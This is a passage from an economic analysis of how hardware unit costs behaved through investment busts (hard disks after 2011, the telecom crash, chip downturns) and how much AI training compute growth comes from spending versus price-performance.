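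The mergers are a second possible explanation. Western Digital announced in March 2011 that it would buy Hitachi's disk business, and Seagate announced in April that it would buy Samsung's. European and US regulators made Western Digital sell some production lines to Toshiba. After these deals, three makers remained, with market shares of roughly 40%, 40% and 20%, according to *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019). *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (Supply Chain HQ, 2012) blamed the mergers for keeping prices up after the floods.

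That is plausible for 2012 and 2013, but higher margins explain little of the later gap, as with memory. By September 2020 a gigabyte cost almost twelve times what it would have if prices had kept falling at the old 30% rate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Western Digital Q1 2027* (2026) reports that Western Digital's gross margin was 43.9% in the autumn of 2025. Even if disk makers had sold at cost before the mergers and later reached that margin, prices would have been only 1.8 times as high for the same production cost. Slower progress would have to explain the rest of the gap.

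Mergers might also slow progress directly, if companies with fewer rivals do less research. Bennato and colleagues found no sign of this at Seagate. Its research spending, patents and number of new products all rose after the merger, and the price per gigabyte of its new models fell. Results for Western Digital were mixed. China's regulator had made it run the business it acquired separately for two years, which prevented most of the savings from merging.

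The price analysis is the weakest part of that study. It covers 1,931 disk models sold on Amazon, but uses each model's May 2017 price instead of its launch price. The economists justify this with ten models whose prices dipped and then returned to about where they started. But those price histories begin in 2012, when the shortage was still inflating prices.

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studied the industry's consolidation from a dozen makers to three over twenty years. It found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, which means that losing a competitor makes little difference to innovation on the flat part of the curve. It is difficult to tell whether the industry was still on the flat part when it went from five makers to three.

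Flash memory is the third possible cause of the slowdown. Bennato and colleagues note that disk sales have fallen since 2011 as flash drives spread and people bought fewer desktop computers. Selling fewer drives leaves less money for research, which could slow the growth of density. But flash hardly competed with disks on price. In April 2011 it cost $2.00 per gigabyte in *Cost Comparisons*, 44 times as much as disk storage, and in September 2022 it still cost five times as much. Data centres also kept needing more disk capacity, and Seagate's research spending rose. Flash may have made disks a less attractive long-term investment, but it is unconvincing as the main cause of a sudden slowdown.

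Timing helps only modestly in choosing between these explanations, because all three developments happened in about the same years. McCallum's price was already stuck near $0.040 from January to October 2011, before the floods, and the pause began before either company had announced its merger. Fontana (2012) also describes disk prices as stable in 2010 and 2011 in *Memory Landscape for TAPE, HDD, NAND Flash*, although McCallum's cheapest listings fell steeply in 2010. The pause may mean nothing, since prices had also barely moved between September 2006 and February 2008 before halving within the year.

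The length of the slowdown is better evidence, because prices still fell only 8% or 9% a year after 2015, when the shortage had ended and any increase in margins had already affected prices. Limits on density are the most natural explanation, though the mergers probably kept prices high for longer after the floods. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* also treats the lack of progress from 2011 to 2015 as part of a longer flattening.

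The slowdown is hard to dismiss as noise. In September 2020, the price was 3.7 standard deviations above a random-walk forecast based on the 20 years before the floods. Part of that gap comes from the change of slope after 2002. Against a forecast based only on the 2002–11 slope, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Disk prices in the AI boom

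*Cost Comparisons* put the price of disk storage at about $0.019 per gigabyte by 2022. AI data centres have since pushed prices up sharply. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that disk and flash drives have both doubled in price, and *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year* (Brosdahl, 2026) found the same for external disks. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reported that contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row by June 2026, with the increases getting larger. It attributed the rises to makers serving data centres first, which left too few ordinary drives for everyone else. About 90% of Seagate's capacity now goes to business customers, who are already trying to secure drives for 2029, according to *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026).

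Western Digital's accounts show that most of the increase is margin. In the quarter it reported in October 2026, revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier and the gross margin had risen from 43.9% to 58.1%. Total production costs therefore rose about 16%. Compton attributes the revenue growth entirely to pricing, but also reports that the capacity shipped grew, by less than 25%. The possible range is then:

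| Growth in capacity shipped | Price per gigabyte | Cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +55% | +16% |
| 10% | +41% | +5% |
| 25% | +24% | −7% |

In every case the price rose much more than the cost, so the current episode is best seen as a temporary price swing on top of a cost trend that was already slow. Western Digital's managers think the price increases could slow after another three or four quarters.

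As with memory, a price increase erases more years of progress when prices have been falling slowly. If prices fall 8% a year, a doubling cancels more than eight years of progress, compared with about two years at the old rate of 30%.

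## Bandwidth after the telecom crash

Between 2000 and 2003, US telecom companies cut their capital spending by half. The price of sending data over the internet fell 82% in the same three years, while traffic kept roughly doubling every year. People often cite the episode as a crash that left cheap infrastructure behind. Unlike chips and disks, which buyers take away and eventually throw out, a cable in the ground stays on the market whoever owns it, so a glut can last for years after construction stops.

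### Trenches, fibre and electronics

Much of the cost of a fibre network is digging trenches and installing ducts, the pipes that hold the cable. The ducts last for decades, and replacing the fibre inside them is fairly cheap, according to Transformer. This is one reason people dispute whether AI data centres, with their short-lived chips, would leave behind comparably cheap capacity. *Communications Equipment* (Doms, 2005) also describes the fibre itself as relatively cheap. The electronics that "light" it, mainly lasers, receivers and switches, cost much more. Doms estimates that spending on them tripled from $7.2 billion in 1997 to $22.1 billion in 2000.

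Once a trench is open, extra fibre strands cost little to add, so builders lay more than they need and leave the rest without electronics. These unlit strands are called *dark fibre*.

*Wavelength-division multiplexing* (WDM) sends many colours of light down one strand of fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Around 2002, a strand with 80 colours at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) each could carry 800 Gbps. An owner can add colours by changing the electronics, without digging. After WDM reached the market, the capacity of the best systems doubled every 18 to 24 months, according to Lightwave's *Success grows hand-in-hand with irony*.

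Undersea cables give the best idea of what this did to unit cost. *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000) lists the construction cost and capacity of transatlantic cables. The cost per Gbps fell from $744 million for TAT-8 in 1988 to $2.4 million for a cable Level 3 planned for 2001. This is a 36% fall per year, and the pace was almost the same before and after 1995.

### The hundred-day myth

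In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean it was growing more than twelvefold a year. The claim came from UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance core, or backbone. Dreazen wrote in The Wall Street Journal that more than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed the claim.

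UUNET measured growth by multiplying the bandwidth of its links by their length, according to a source inside the company whom Galbi cites at second hand. Extending a network from 100 to 1,000 miles without changing the bandwidth of its links would therefore count as tenfold growth, even if customers sent no more data.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko had been arguing that traffic was only doubling each year. In *Internet growth*, he accepts that it briefly doubled about every three months in 1995–96, but shows that this could not have lasted. The US backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of doubling every three months would have raised this to 240 million terabytes a month, or 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps) for each of 500 million users, day and night. Most people had modems with a top speed of 0.028 Mbps and used them for less than an hour a day.

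Odlyzko also had detailed records from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. Traffic on its link from the United States grew 88% a year from 1996 to 2001, while the link's capacity grew 165% a year. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of this badly congested link in late 1998, traffic growth picked up only briefly. This is strong evidence against the slogan that demand for bandwidth was insatiable, though it comes from a single network.

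The other mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to long-distance networks as a whole. At the end of 1997, the internet used only a tenth of their bandwidth. The table extends the growth rates for each kind of traffic from *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002).

| | Bandwidth at end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth at end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
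| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's figure. Odlyzko estimates that over the same four years the miles of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and WDM multiplied the capacity of each strand by 100, so potential capacity grew 500-fold. The builders' plans were reasonable given their assumption that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, but that assumption was badly wrong. At that rate, total demand would have risen about a thousandfold, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been too small.

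The internet pioneer Larry Roberts did not accept Odlyzko's estimate and claimed that internet traffic was growing fourfold a year. Odlyzko doubted this claim in *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study of Internet traffic*. Even fourfold annual growth in internet traffic would have raised total demand only 28-fold in four years.

The 500-fold figure is an upper limit because it assumes that owners equipped every strand with the best electronics. Most never did, because they had no use for the capacity. In mid-2002 the busiest internet route, from New York to Washington, had a capacity of about 140 Gbps, less than a fifth of what one fully equipped strand could carry. By late 2002, average traffic on all US backbones totaled about 300 Gbps by Odlyzko's estimate and 500 Gbps by another analyst's, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. The excess was too large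 to be explained by the need to reach many cities and keep spare capacity for peaks and breakdowns.

### Spending, prices and traffic

The main price series comes from William Norton, who has asked network operators since 1998 what they pay for *internet transit*. A network that buys transit pays a larger network a monthly rate per Mbps to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet. The table uses Norton's prices from DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010* (2010) and figures for capital spending by US telephone, mobile and cable companies from Brogan's *Latest Data Show Broadband Investment Surged in 2013* (2014). "Wireline" covers telephone companies' fixed networks, including fibre. Circuit prices are from Galbi and traffic estimates are from Odlyzko.

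| Year | Capital spending ($bn) | Of which wireline ($bn) | Transit ($ per Mbps per month) | 45 Mbps long-distance circuit ($ per month) | US backbone traffic in December (thousand terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55 | 39 | | 5,554 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 65 | 45 | | 5,260 | 2.5–4 |
| 1998 | 72 | 51 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 5–8 |
| 1999 | 92 | 66 | 800 | 4,750 | 10–16 |
| 2000 | 118 | 79 | 675 | | 20–35 |
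| 2001 | 111 | 68 | 400 | | 40–70 |
| 2002 | 72 | 34 | 200 | | 80–140 |
| 2003 | 57 | 27 | 120 | | |
| 2004 | 58 | 25 | 90 | | |
| 2005 | 62 | 26 | 75 | | |

Premise 1 holds. Total spending fell 39% in two years and wireline spending fell 57%, both far more than the 20% drop that defines a bust. Spending barely fell in 2001 because many companies had signed construction contracts lasting two or three years, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*. USTelecom's *2022 Broadband Capex Report* (2023) shows that spending reached a 21-year high of $102.4 billion in 2022 but remained below its 2000 peak, even without adjusting for inflation.

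Traffic quadrupled between December 2000 and December 2002, and networks could carry it because the capacity was already in the ground. In the first section's hypothetical bust, a 40% cut in spending reduced the number of units bought. Purchases of new network capacity may well have shrunk after the telecom crash too, but usage did not depend on them.

Total spending can rise even when prices fall. The transit price fell 70% in those two years while traffic quadrupled, so if customers had paid Norton's price for all of that traffic, the total bill would have risen by about a fifth. This fits Odlyzko's argument in *What caused the telecom crash* that revenue from telecom services kept rising and the real crash was among equipment suppliers.

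Wireline spending did not recover after the crash and stayed between $25 billion and $32 billion a year from 2003 to 2013. Brogan's figures imply that US data traffic nevertheless grew about 420-fold between 2000 and 2013.

### How good are the prices?

In DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?*, Norton describes asking 30 to 50 people about transit prices a few times a year, discarding the outliers and choosing a figure from the middle of the rest, and warns that the results are very rough indications. The price per Mbps depends heavily on how much a customer buys. Norton (2004), in *Current street prices for US Internet Transit*, gives prices from $125 per Mbps for a commitment of 1 Mbps down to $30 per Mbps for 1,000 Mbps. A few days later, Norton reported that about 20 network operators had replied and that most of them thought these figures sounded right.

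The $90 in the table for 2004 is therefore a small customer's price. Prices may have fallen faster for larger customers. Odlyzko put transit at about $150 in December 2002 for a 155 Mbps link, and Norton's price for 100 Mbps was $45 by August 2004. If the two figures are comparable, the price fell about 50% a year, compared with the table's 33% a year from 2002 to 2004.

The average price of long-distance circuits, which connect two fixed points, fell only 5% a year during the boom, from 1995 to 1999, while the cost of building transatlantic capacity fell 36% a year. Galbi, then an economist at the US telecom regulator, offers a reason for such a gap, at least in local networks. Networks are expensive to build but cheap to run, so companies try to avoid price wars, which can ruin everyone involved. A customer who needs a line between two particular buildings may also have few sellers to choose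 from.

Galbi's figures stop in 2000. In 2010, according to DrPeering, a 10 Gbps circuit from Budapest to Frankfurt cost about $6,000 a month, or $0.60 per Mbps. The American circuit of 1999 cost $106 per Mbps, which implies a fall of about 37% a year. Some of this is a bulk discount, since large circuits have always been cheaper per Mbps, and the two prices come from different continents. They also cannot show how much of the fall came during the bust.

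### Did the bust make bandwidth cheaper?

The transit series allows a more direct test:

| Period | Yearly fall in transit price |
|---|---|
| 1998–2000, end of the boom | 25% |
| 2000–03, crash | 44% |
| 2003–05 | 21% |
| 2005–08 | 46% |
| 2008–10 | 35% |

Prices fell much faster during the crash than before it. But they fell just as fast in 2005–08, when telecom spending was rising to about $70 billion a year, so prices can fall this fast without a bust. The later rates are uncertain, because *IP Backbone Traffic* (2010) reports a decline of 25% a year in major cities from 2007, compared with 42% in Norton's figures.

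Better electronics could explain most of the fall during the crash. If the cost of carrying traffic kept falling by 36% a year, the rate for the transatlantic cables, a price that fell with it would have gone from $675 in 2000 to $177 in 2003. The actual price in 2003 was $120, about a third lower, so the glut and the bankruptcies may also have pushed prices down. By 2005, however, the actual price was $75, close to the $72 that the same calculation gives.

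Most of the discount disappears if the calculation starts in 1998. The predicted price is $492 in 2000 and $129 in 2003, so the actual price in 2003 was only about 7% lower than predicted. On this reading, transit was overpriced at the height of the boom, and the crash mostly brought the price back to where falling costs would have taken it anyway. Two years of rough data are not enough to tell which starting point is better. With either one, the crash looks like a temporary price swing rather than a lasting gain.

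Bankruptcy probably lowered prices less than people tend to assume. Suppose that carrying 1 Mbps for a month costs $130, of which $30 is the cash cost of running the network and $100 repays the cost of building it. A glut pushes the price down to $60. The owner keeps selling, as memory makers do, because stopping would save only $30. But it cannot repay its lenders, so it fails, and a buyer gets the network for a tenth of what it cost to build. The buyer's full cost is $40, so it makes a profit at the same $60 price.

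The price was $60 both before and after the bankruptcy, but it can last longer now because the new owner can afford to keep charging it. The new owner might also cut prices further to win customers, which would put pressure on rivals still carrying their old debts. Bankruptcy shifts part of the cost of the old capacity to the lenders, but it does not make new capacity cheaper to produce, because a company that had to dig a new trench would still face the full cost of $130.

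Global Crossing had 165,000 kilometres of fibre and debts of $12.4 billion when it collapsed in January 2002, according to Caslon. That is about $75,000 of debt per kilometre. In Norton's figures, the price of transit halved in 2002, but it had already fallen 41% in 2001, so it is hard to attribute much of the drop to the bankruptcies.

Excess supply is a better explanation for whatever discount there was, and it began before the crash. The boom created the excess capacity, and the cut in spending stopped companies from adding to it. On Band-X, an exchange where companies traded bandwidth, a worldwide price index fell 63% between October 1998 and July 2000, or 43% a year, while investment was close to its peak. Only a small share of bandwidth was traded on exchanges, but exchange prices were the most likely to react quickly to a glut.

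Few households would have noticed the glut in backbone capacity, because most of the expense of an internet connection was in the local lines, where there was no comparable glut. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that carrying all US backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year at transit prices, while the market for business internet connections was worth about $15 billion. For a home broadband user, the backbone's share came to around $3 a month.

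### Equipment makers and the end of the glut

The crash cut equipment makers' market value by $1 trillion in the year to March 2001, according to the Economic Policy Institute. By September 2003 there had been hundreds of telecom bankruptcies, and analysts described the move to new kinds of equipment in city networks as "virtually dead for now", according to Lightwave's *Carriers' capital expenditures seen bottoming out by year's end* (2003). Companies in that position have less money for research and fewer customers for new products.

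Equipment nevertheless kept getting cheaper. Byrne and Corrado (2015) estimate in *Recent Trends in Communications Equipment Prices* that quality-adjusted prices fell 11.3% a year in 1995–2000 and 10.9% a year in 2000–05. The decline slowed to 9.4% a year in 2005–10, then sped up to 13.4% a year in 2010–14.

The figures for 2000–05 support premise 2, but five-year averages can hide a pause. If prices had not fallen at all in one of those years, a fall of 13.4% in each of the other four would give the same average. Cuts in research would also take time to affect prices, so the slower decline of 2005–10 might be a delayed effect of the crash. If so, the effect was small. Equipment was about 11% more expensive in 2010 than it would have been if prices had kept falling at their late-1990s rate. The index also includes mobile phones and office telephone systems, so it is only a rough guide to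 the price of equipment that sends data over fibre.

The excess of electronics was smaller than the excess of fibre, and Odlyzko expected obsolescence to make it less of a problem. He suggested treating long-distance fibre as a free resource. At the end of 2001, potential capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand. If total demand had then doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up. At the 54% yearly growth in backbone traffic that *IP Backbone Traffic* reports for 2010, it would have taken eleven. Better electronics would have made the supply last even longer.

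Transit prices were falling more slowly by the time the glut might have run out. *IP transit prices fall 14% annually* (2015) cites data from the research firm TeleGeography showing that the median price in Los Angeles and Miami fell 14% a year to $1.20 in 2015. In 2010, Norton had projected a 2015 price of $0.63 by extending the earlier rate of decline.

Wireline companies spent only $28 billion in 2013, little more than at the bottom of the bust, so they did not yet have to rebuild on anything like the scale of the 1990s. This weakens the case that cheap transit had depended on leftover fibre. Slower traffic growth may be part of the explanation, because a network's fixed cost per unit of traffic then falls more slowly. Traffic growth has since slowed a great deal. Traffic at the exchange points where networks meet rose 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024, according to *Five Blind Men and the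 Internet* (2025).

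## Why unit costs kept falling when spending collapsed

Chip makers cut their equipment purchases by about 60% in each of the two large busts, and transistors still got cheaper. Premise 3 is that whatever made this possible would work again, so the cause matters. Five explanations have some evidence, most of it from chips, and each depends on a condition that a longer or deeper bust could remove.

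### The next generation was nearly ready

Intel's revenue fell 21% in 2001, but the company raised its capital spending from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion. According to Intel's *2001 Annual Report*, production on the new 130 nm process started months ahead of schedule, and four factories were soon using it. Intel had also begun switching to 300 mm wafers, which it expected to cut the cost of making each chip by 30%.

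Intel cut its spending a year later. In January 2002, it planned to spend about $5.5 billion that year (Intel, 2002), but it spent $4.7 billion, 36% less than in 2001, according to its *2002 Annual Report*. By then it had already bought much of the equipment for the 130 nm process. The next process, the delayed 90 nm, was the first that Intel had to equip on a reduced budget, so the timing is as consistent with a shortage of money as with engineering trouble.

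Something similar happened in the financial crisis. On 10 February 2009, Intel gave the first public demonstration of a working 32 nm processor, according to its announcement, *2-Year Plan to Focus on Leading-Edge Technologies* (2009). Lehman Brothers had failed five months earlier, so Intel must have done most of the development before the worst of the crisis.

If a company stops developing new processes during a bust, the ones it has already finished will keep lowering its costs for a while, but then costs will level off. Intel was unusually well placed to keep developing new processes, with enough cash in 2001 to buy back $4.0 billion of its own shares.

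### Companies cut expansion before upgrades

A chip maker can spend its equipment budget on more of the machines it already has or on upgrading to a newer process. Only upgrades lower unit cost much, because transistors get cheaper mainly by shrinking, according to *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004). A second factory with the same tools makes twice as many transistors at the same cost each, so cancelling it reduces the company's output but hardly changes its unit cost.

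Managers seem to have reasoned this way. Intel told its shareholders in 2001 that "capacity wilts like lettuce", meaning that a company can have too many old production lines and still be short of new ones. Siliconindia reported that the vast majority of the industry's purchases of wafer-processing equipment in 2009 were for technology upgrades. When the largest companies began spending again late that year, they focused on bringing the newest technology to more of their factories.

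In February 2009, Intel announced that it would spend $7 billion over two years to equip existing American sites for the 32 nm process, its largest investment ever in a new process. Less than a month earlier, it had said it would close several plants that made older, less efficient designs, according to Internet News' *Intel Vows $7 Billion for U.S. Plants* (2009). Analysts considered the $7 billion in line with the company's usual budget, as Benton's *Intel to invest $7 billion in U.S. as recession deepens* (2009) noted. Intel was mostly maintaining its spending on upgrades while it cut elsewhere.

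Companies can keep upgrading by cutting expansion only while they have expansion left to cut. At the bottom of the two busts, the industry bought about two-fifths as much equipment as at the peak. Upgrades could have continued at full pace only if they took up no more than two-fifths of the budget during the boom. That is a guess, but it is plausible because companies expand most in a boom.

Memory makers had less room to do this than logic chip makers. They cut capital spending by 54% in 2009, from an already depressed level, while logic chip makers cut theirs by 26%. At least some memory makers probably had to postpone upgrades as well.

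### Research budgets fell much less

Worldwide research spending by chip companies has fallen in only four years since the 1980s, according to IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022). It dropped 10% in 2001, 1% in 2002, 10% in 2009 and 1% in 2019. Research spending therefore fell 11% over the dot-com bust, while equipment purchases fell 59%.

US government figures differ for individual years. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), which reports BEA estimates, shows research spending on semiconductors and other electronic components rising 16% in 2001, then falling 9% in 2002 and 6% in 2009. The series covers only the United States and includes more than chips, which may explain the disagreement about 2001. On either measure, companies cut research far less than capital spending.

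Individual companies also largely maintained their research spending. Intel reduced its research budget by 3% in 2001 and raised it by 5% in 2002, the year it cut capital spending by more than a third. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer of chips that other companies design, increased its research spending every year from 1998 to 2012 except 2009, when it fell slightly, according to IC Insights.

The comparison slightly exaggerates how hard companies tried to protect research, because some of the fall in capital spending would have happened without a bust. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) attributes American companies' cuts in 2001–03 to the completion of large new factories and to greater use of contract manufacturers.

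Research can lower costs even when a company buys no new equipment. Gordon Moore calculated that the number of components on a chip rose about 65,000-fold between 1960 and 1975. As Flamm recounts, Moore credited a factor of 32 to smaller components, 20 to larger chips and 100 to clever design. Moore thought clever design could contribute at most another factor of four.

Steady research budgets may not be enough, however, because each chip generation is harder to develop than the last. Hutcheson (2005), in *The R&D Crisis*, estimated that research spending by chip makers and their equipment suppliers was growing 12% a year, about twice as fast as chip sales. After an 11% fall over two years, a budget would be 29% lower than if it had kept growing at that rate.

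Hutcheson was most worried about the equipment suppliers. Their market had stayed flat after the dot-com bust, so they were limiting their research and leaving more of it to the chip makers. If research spending had kept growing at 12% a year, it would have reached an unaffordable 40% of chip sales by 2020. Hutcheson concluded that progress would slow unless the industry got more out of each dollar of research.

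Research spending did grow more slowly than that. American chip companies increased theirs by about 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2024, and chip makers worldwide spent 14.5% of sales on research in 2020. Progress in logic chips and memory also slowed. This fits Hutcheson's warning, but physical limits would probably have slowed progress however much companies spent.

### Spending recovered quickly

Between 1983 and 2010, every double-digit fall in the industry's capital spending led to a surge of at least 45% within two years, according to IC Insights. The largest increase usually came in the second year of the recovery. Chip makers tended to wait for four to six good quarters before raising their budgets substantially, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Capital Spending Rebound Fails to Materialize in 2015* (2016) explains. Finished research therefore had to last only a few years before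 spending recovered.

A 45% rise after a 59% fall brings spending back to only about three-fifths of its peak. Jewell (2023), in *Semiconductor CapEx down in 2023*, calculates that capital spending averaged 29% of chip sales in the five years to 2000 and 18% in the five years to 2012.

Transistor costs fell quickly for much of that period, so the industry evidently did not need to invest at the rate of the late 1990s. Progress later slowed, and it did not return to its old pace even though the average had climbed back to 27% by 2022. This makes it less likely that the slowdown was a delayed result of investing less.

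Recoveries in capital spending have also become less reliable. After the downturn of 2012–13, spending fell 1% in 2015, rose 4% in 2016, and did not increase sharply again until 2017, when it grew 41%. IC Insights interpreted this as a sign that the industry was maturing. Jewell expected spending to fall 14% in 2023, with much deeper cuts at the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron. Spending rose 7% in 2025, and van Gerven (2026), in *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026*, reports a forecast of 20% growth for 2026. Mild falls lead to mild recoveries, so these cases do not prove that spending would recover slowly from a severe bust, but they make it harder to assume a quick recovery.

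### Weak producers left

Average cost also falls when the least efficient producers close. Suppose four companies of equal size have unit costs of 80, 90, 100 and 130, for an average of 100. If the most expensive one closes, the average drops to 90. In an industry whose costs fall 30% a year, that drop equals less than four months of progress. Closures can make up for part of a delay, but they cannot keep costs falling year after year because each one lowers the average only once.

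When loans dry up in a financial crisis, as Hutcheson describes in Chip History, a company with efficient factories but large debts can also fail. If the producer with a cost of 80 in the example above closes, the average cost rises to 107, unless a competitor can afford to take over its factories.

The surviving companies also face less competition, so they may keep more of any cost saving as profit or feel less pressure to develop the next generation quickly. The studies of hard-disk mergers found little evidence of harm to innovation, but the disk industry still had three makers when the mergers ended. Another round of failures in an industry that has already shrunk to three or four companies could do more damage.

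### Less production means less learning

The mechanisms so far mostly concern money. If Wright's law holds, a fall in output slows progress even when companies protect every research project.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War to test whether producing more lowers costs, which data from ordinary times can hardly test. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield with little regard to cost, so falling costs cannot explain most of the growth in orders. Production also rose, levelled off and then fell, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

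Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed to build each car kept falling. Wright's law predicts this because it ties unit costs to cumulative production, which keeps rising as long as the factory makes anything. A trend that depended only on time would look much the same. However, a study of Boeing's Seattle plant found that productivity in building B-17 bombers stopped improving once production slowed.

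To separate the two effects across many products, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated an equation of this form:

*change in log cost = α + β × change in log cumulative production*

Here α is the monthly change in cost that happens regardless of production, and β measures the effect of experience. They applied it to three sets of data:

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Monthly fall regardless of production | Share of the total fall credited to production |
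|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit (152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles) | 14% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Contract prices paid by branches of the War Department | 7% | 0.4% | 46% |

Production thus accounts for roughly half of the fall in cost, as the published version of the study (2022) also concludes. The contract prices are the weakest evidence because the effect of experience on them is not statistically significant in this equation and disappears if each branch has its own time trend.

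A half-and-half split would make a bust about half as harmful as Wright's law alone implies. In the earlier example, where a product's cost had been falling 30% a year, a lasting 30% drop in output erased one year's progress over two years under Wright's law. With half the effect, cost would fall 24% in the first year and 23% in the second, and about six months of progress would be lost. If output never recovered, the yearly fall in cost would gradually slow to 16%, whereas under Wright's law alone it would approach zero.

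These figures are inferred from wartime factories and may not hold for chips, because the factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while the chip industry keeps replacing its products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had no monthly figures on research, so some of the effect they credit to experience may come from research that grew along with production.

A bust could also reduce the part credited to time. That part includes knowledge that spreads from other industries, and most of American manufacturing was running at full capacity during the war. In a computing bust, a chip maker's suppliers and customers would probably be cutting back too.

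Individual companies also face the trap that Hutcheson described, in which a maker that cannot buy new tools can no longer cut its costs as fast as its rivals. If a new generation halves unit cost, a company that misses it has twice the unit costs of its rivals, and the market price will fall with theirs. The company then earns too little to catch up. This can ruin it without slowing the industry, as long as another company can afford the new tools, as Intel could in both busts.

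### How long the research would last

No past bust lasted long enough to show when the supply of finished research runs out, so any estimate is an inference. Suppose a company introduces a new generation every two years and, when the bust begins, has one that needs only equipment to go into production. The next generation, already partly developed, would be due about two years later, and the first one developed entirely during the bust would be due after about four years. Cuts in research would therefore begin to affect costs after two years and have their full effect after four. A shortage of money for equipment could cause delays sooner.

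The damage would depend on the size of the cuts. The table gives rough estimates of how long the first two generations developed entirely during the bust would take. It assumes that each generation needs as much research as two years of spending would fund if the budget grew 12% a year, Hutcheson's figure.

| Research budget from the start of the bust | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
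| Keeps growing 12% a year | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Falls 10%, then grows 12% a year | 2.4 years | 2.3 years |
| Stays flat | 2.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Falls 10%, then stays flat | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 4.7 years | 6.0 years |

A 10% cut in research spending followed by renewed growth delays each generation by only a few months. A budget that stops growing without being cut delays the first generation about as long and the second considerably longer. The delay therefore depends mostly on how soon spending starts growing again. The calculation assumes that a dollar of research always buys the same amount of progress, which is doubtful because companies may drop their least promising projects first.

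By this estimate, a bust would change how fast unit costs fall if it stopped research from growing for about four years or more, or if it kept equipment budgets below the cost of upgrades for nearly as long. Worldwide chip research fell for two years in the dot-com bust and for one year in the financial crisis.

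## How much of the growth in AI training compute comes from spending

The evidence for premise 4, that most of the growth in training compute comes from rising spending, is recent and almost entirely from Epoch AI.

### Splitting the growth into shares

The identity from the first section also holds for a single training run. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. The product is 5.2, very close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly.

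Dividing the credit between the two factors takes logarithms, which add:

ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

Price-performance accounts for 24% of the growth (0.40/1.65), and spending accounts for the other 76%. Improvements in price-performance alone would take about four years to produce the growth that the two together produce in one. With an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.35-fold for price-performance, its share falls to 19%.

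The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the trend in training compute starts in 2020 and the trend in performance per dollar starts in 2023. The result depends on the period used. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Based on these two figures, spending accounts for 61% of the growth in compute. The figures also imply that operations per dollar grew 1.7-fold a year, faster than any of these estimates for chips. Companies may have made up the difference by keeping their chips busier, but the evidence for that covers only 22 models.

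*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) attributed 21% of the growth to hardware progress. It calculated the growth of spending by subtracting hardware progress from the total, so it would have counted any other contribution as spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is a better check because it estimates costs separately. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so spending accounted for about 70% of the growth.

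### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI gives the figure of 1.49 a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66, which puts the hardware share between 20% and 29%. The figure is based on purchase prices for the chips alone, without servers or buildings, and on the peak performance in each chip's specifications. Real workloads often run well below that peak.

Because average performance per dollar is weighted by spending, a new chip raises it only when companies buy that chip in bulk. From early 2023 to mid-2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, and performance per dollar improved only 6% a year. Spending then shifted to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and by the end of 2025 a dollar bought 2.4 times as much performance as it had eighteen months earlier.

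The steady 49% a year is therefore a trend fitted to one flat stretch and one jump. A longer comparison supports it, though. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, which also works out at 49% a year.

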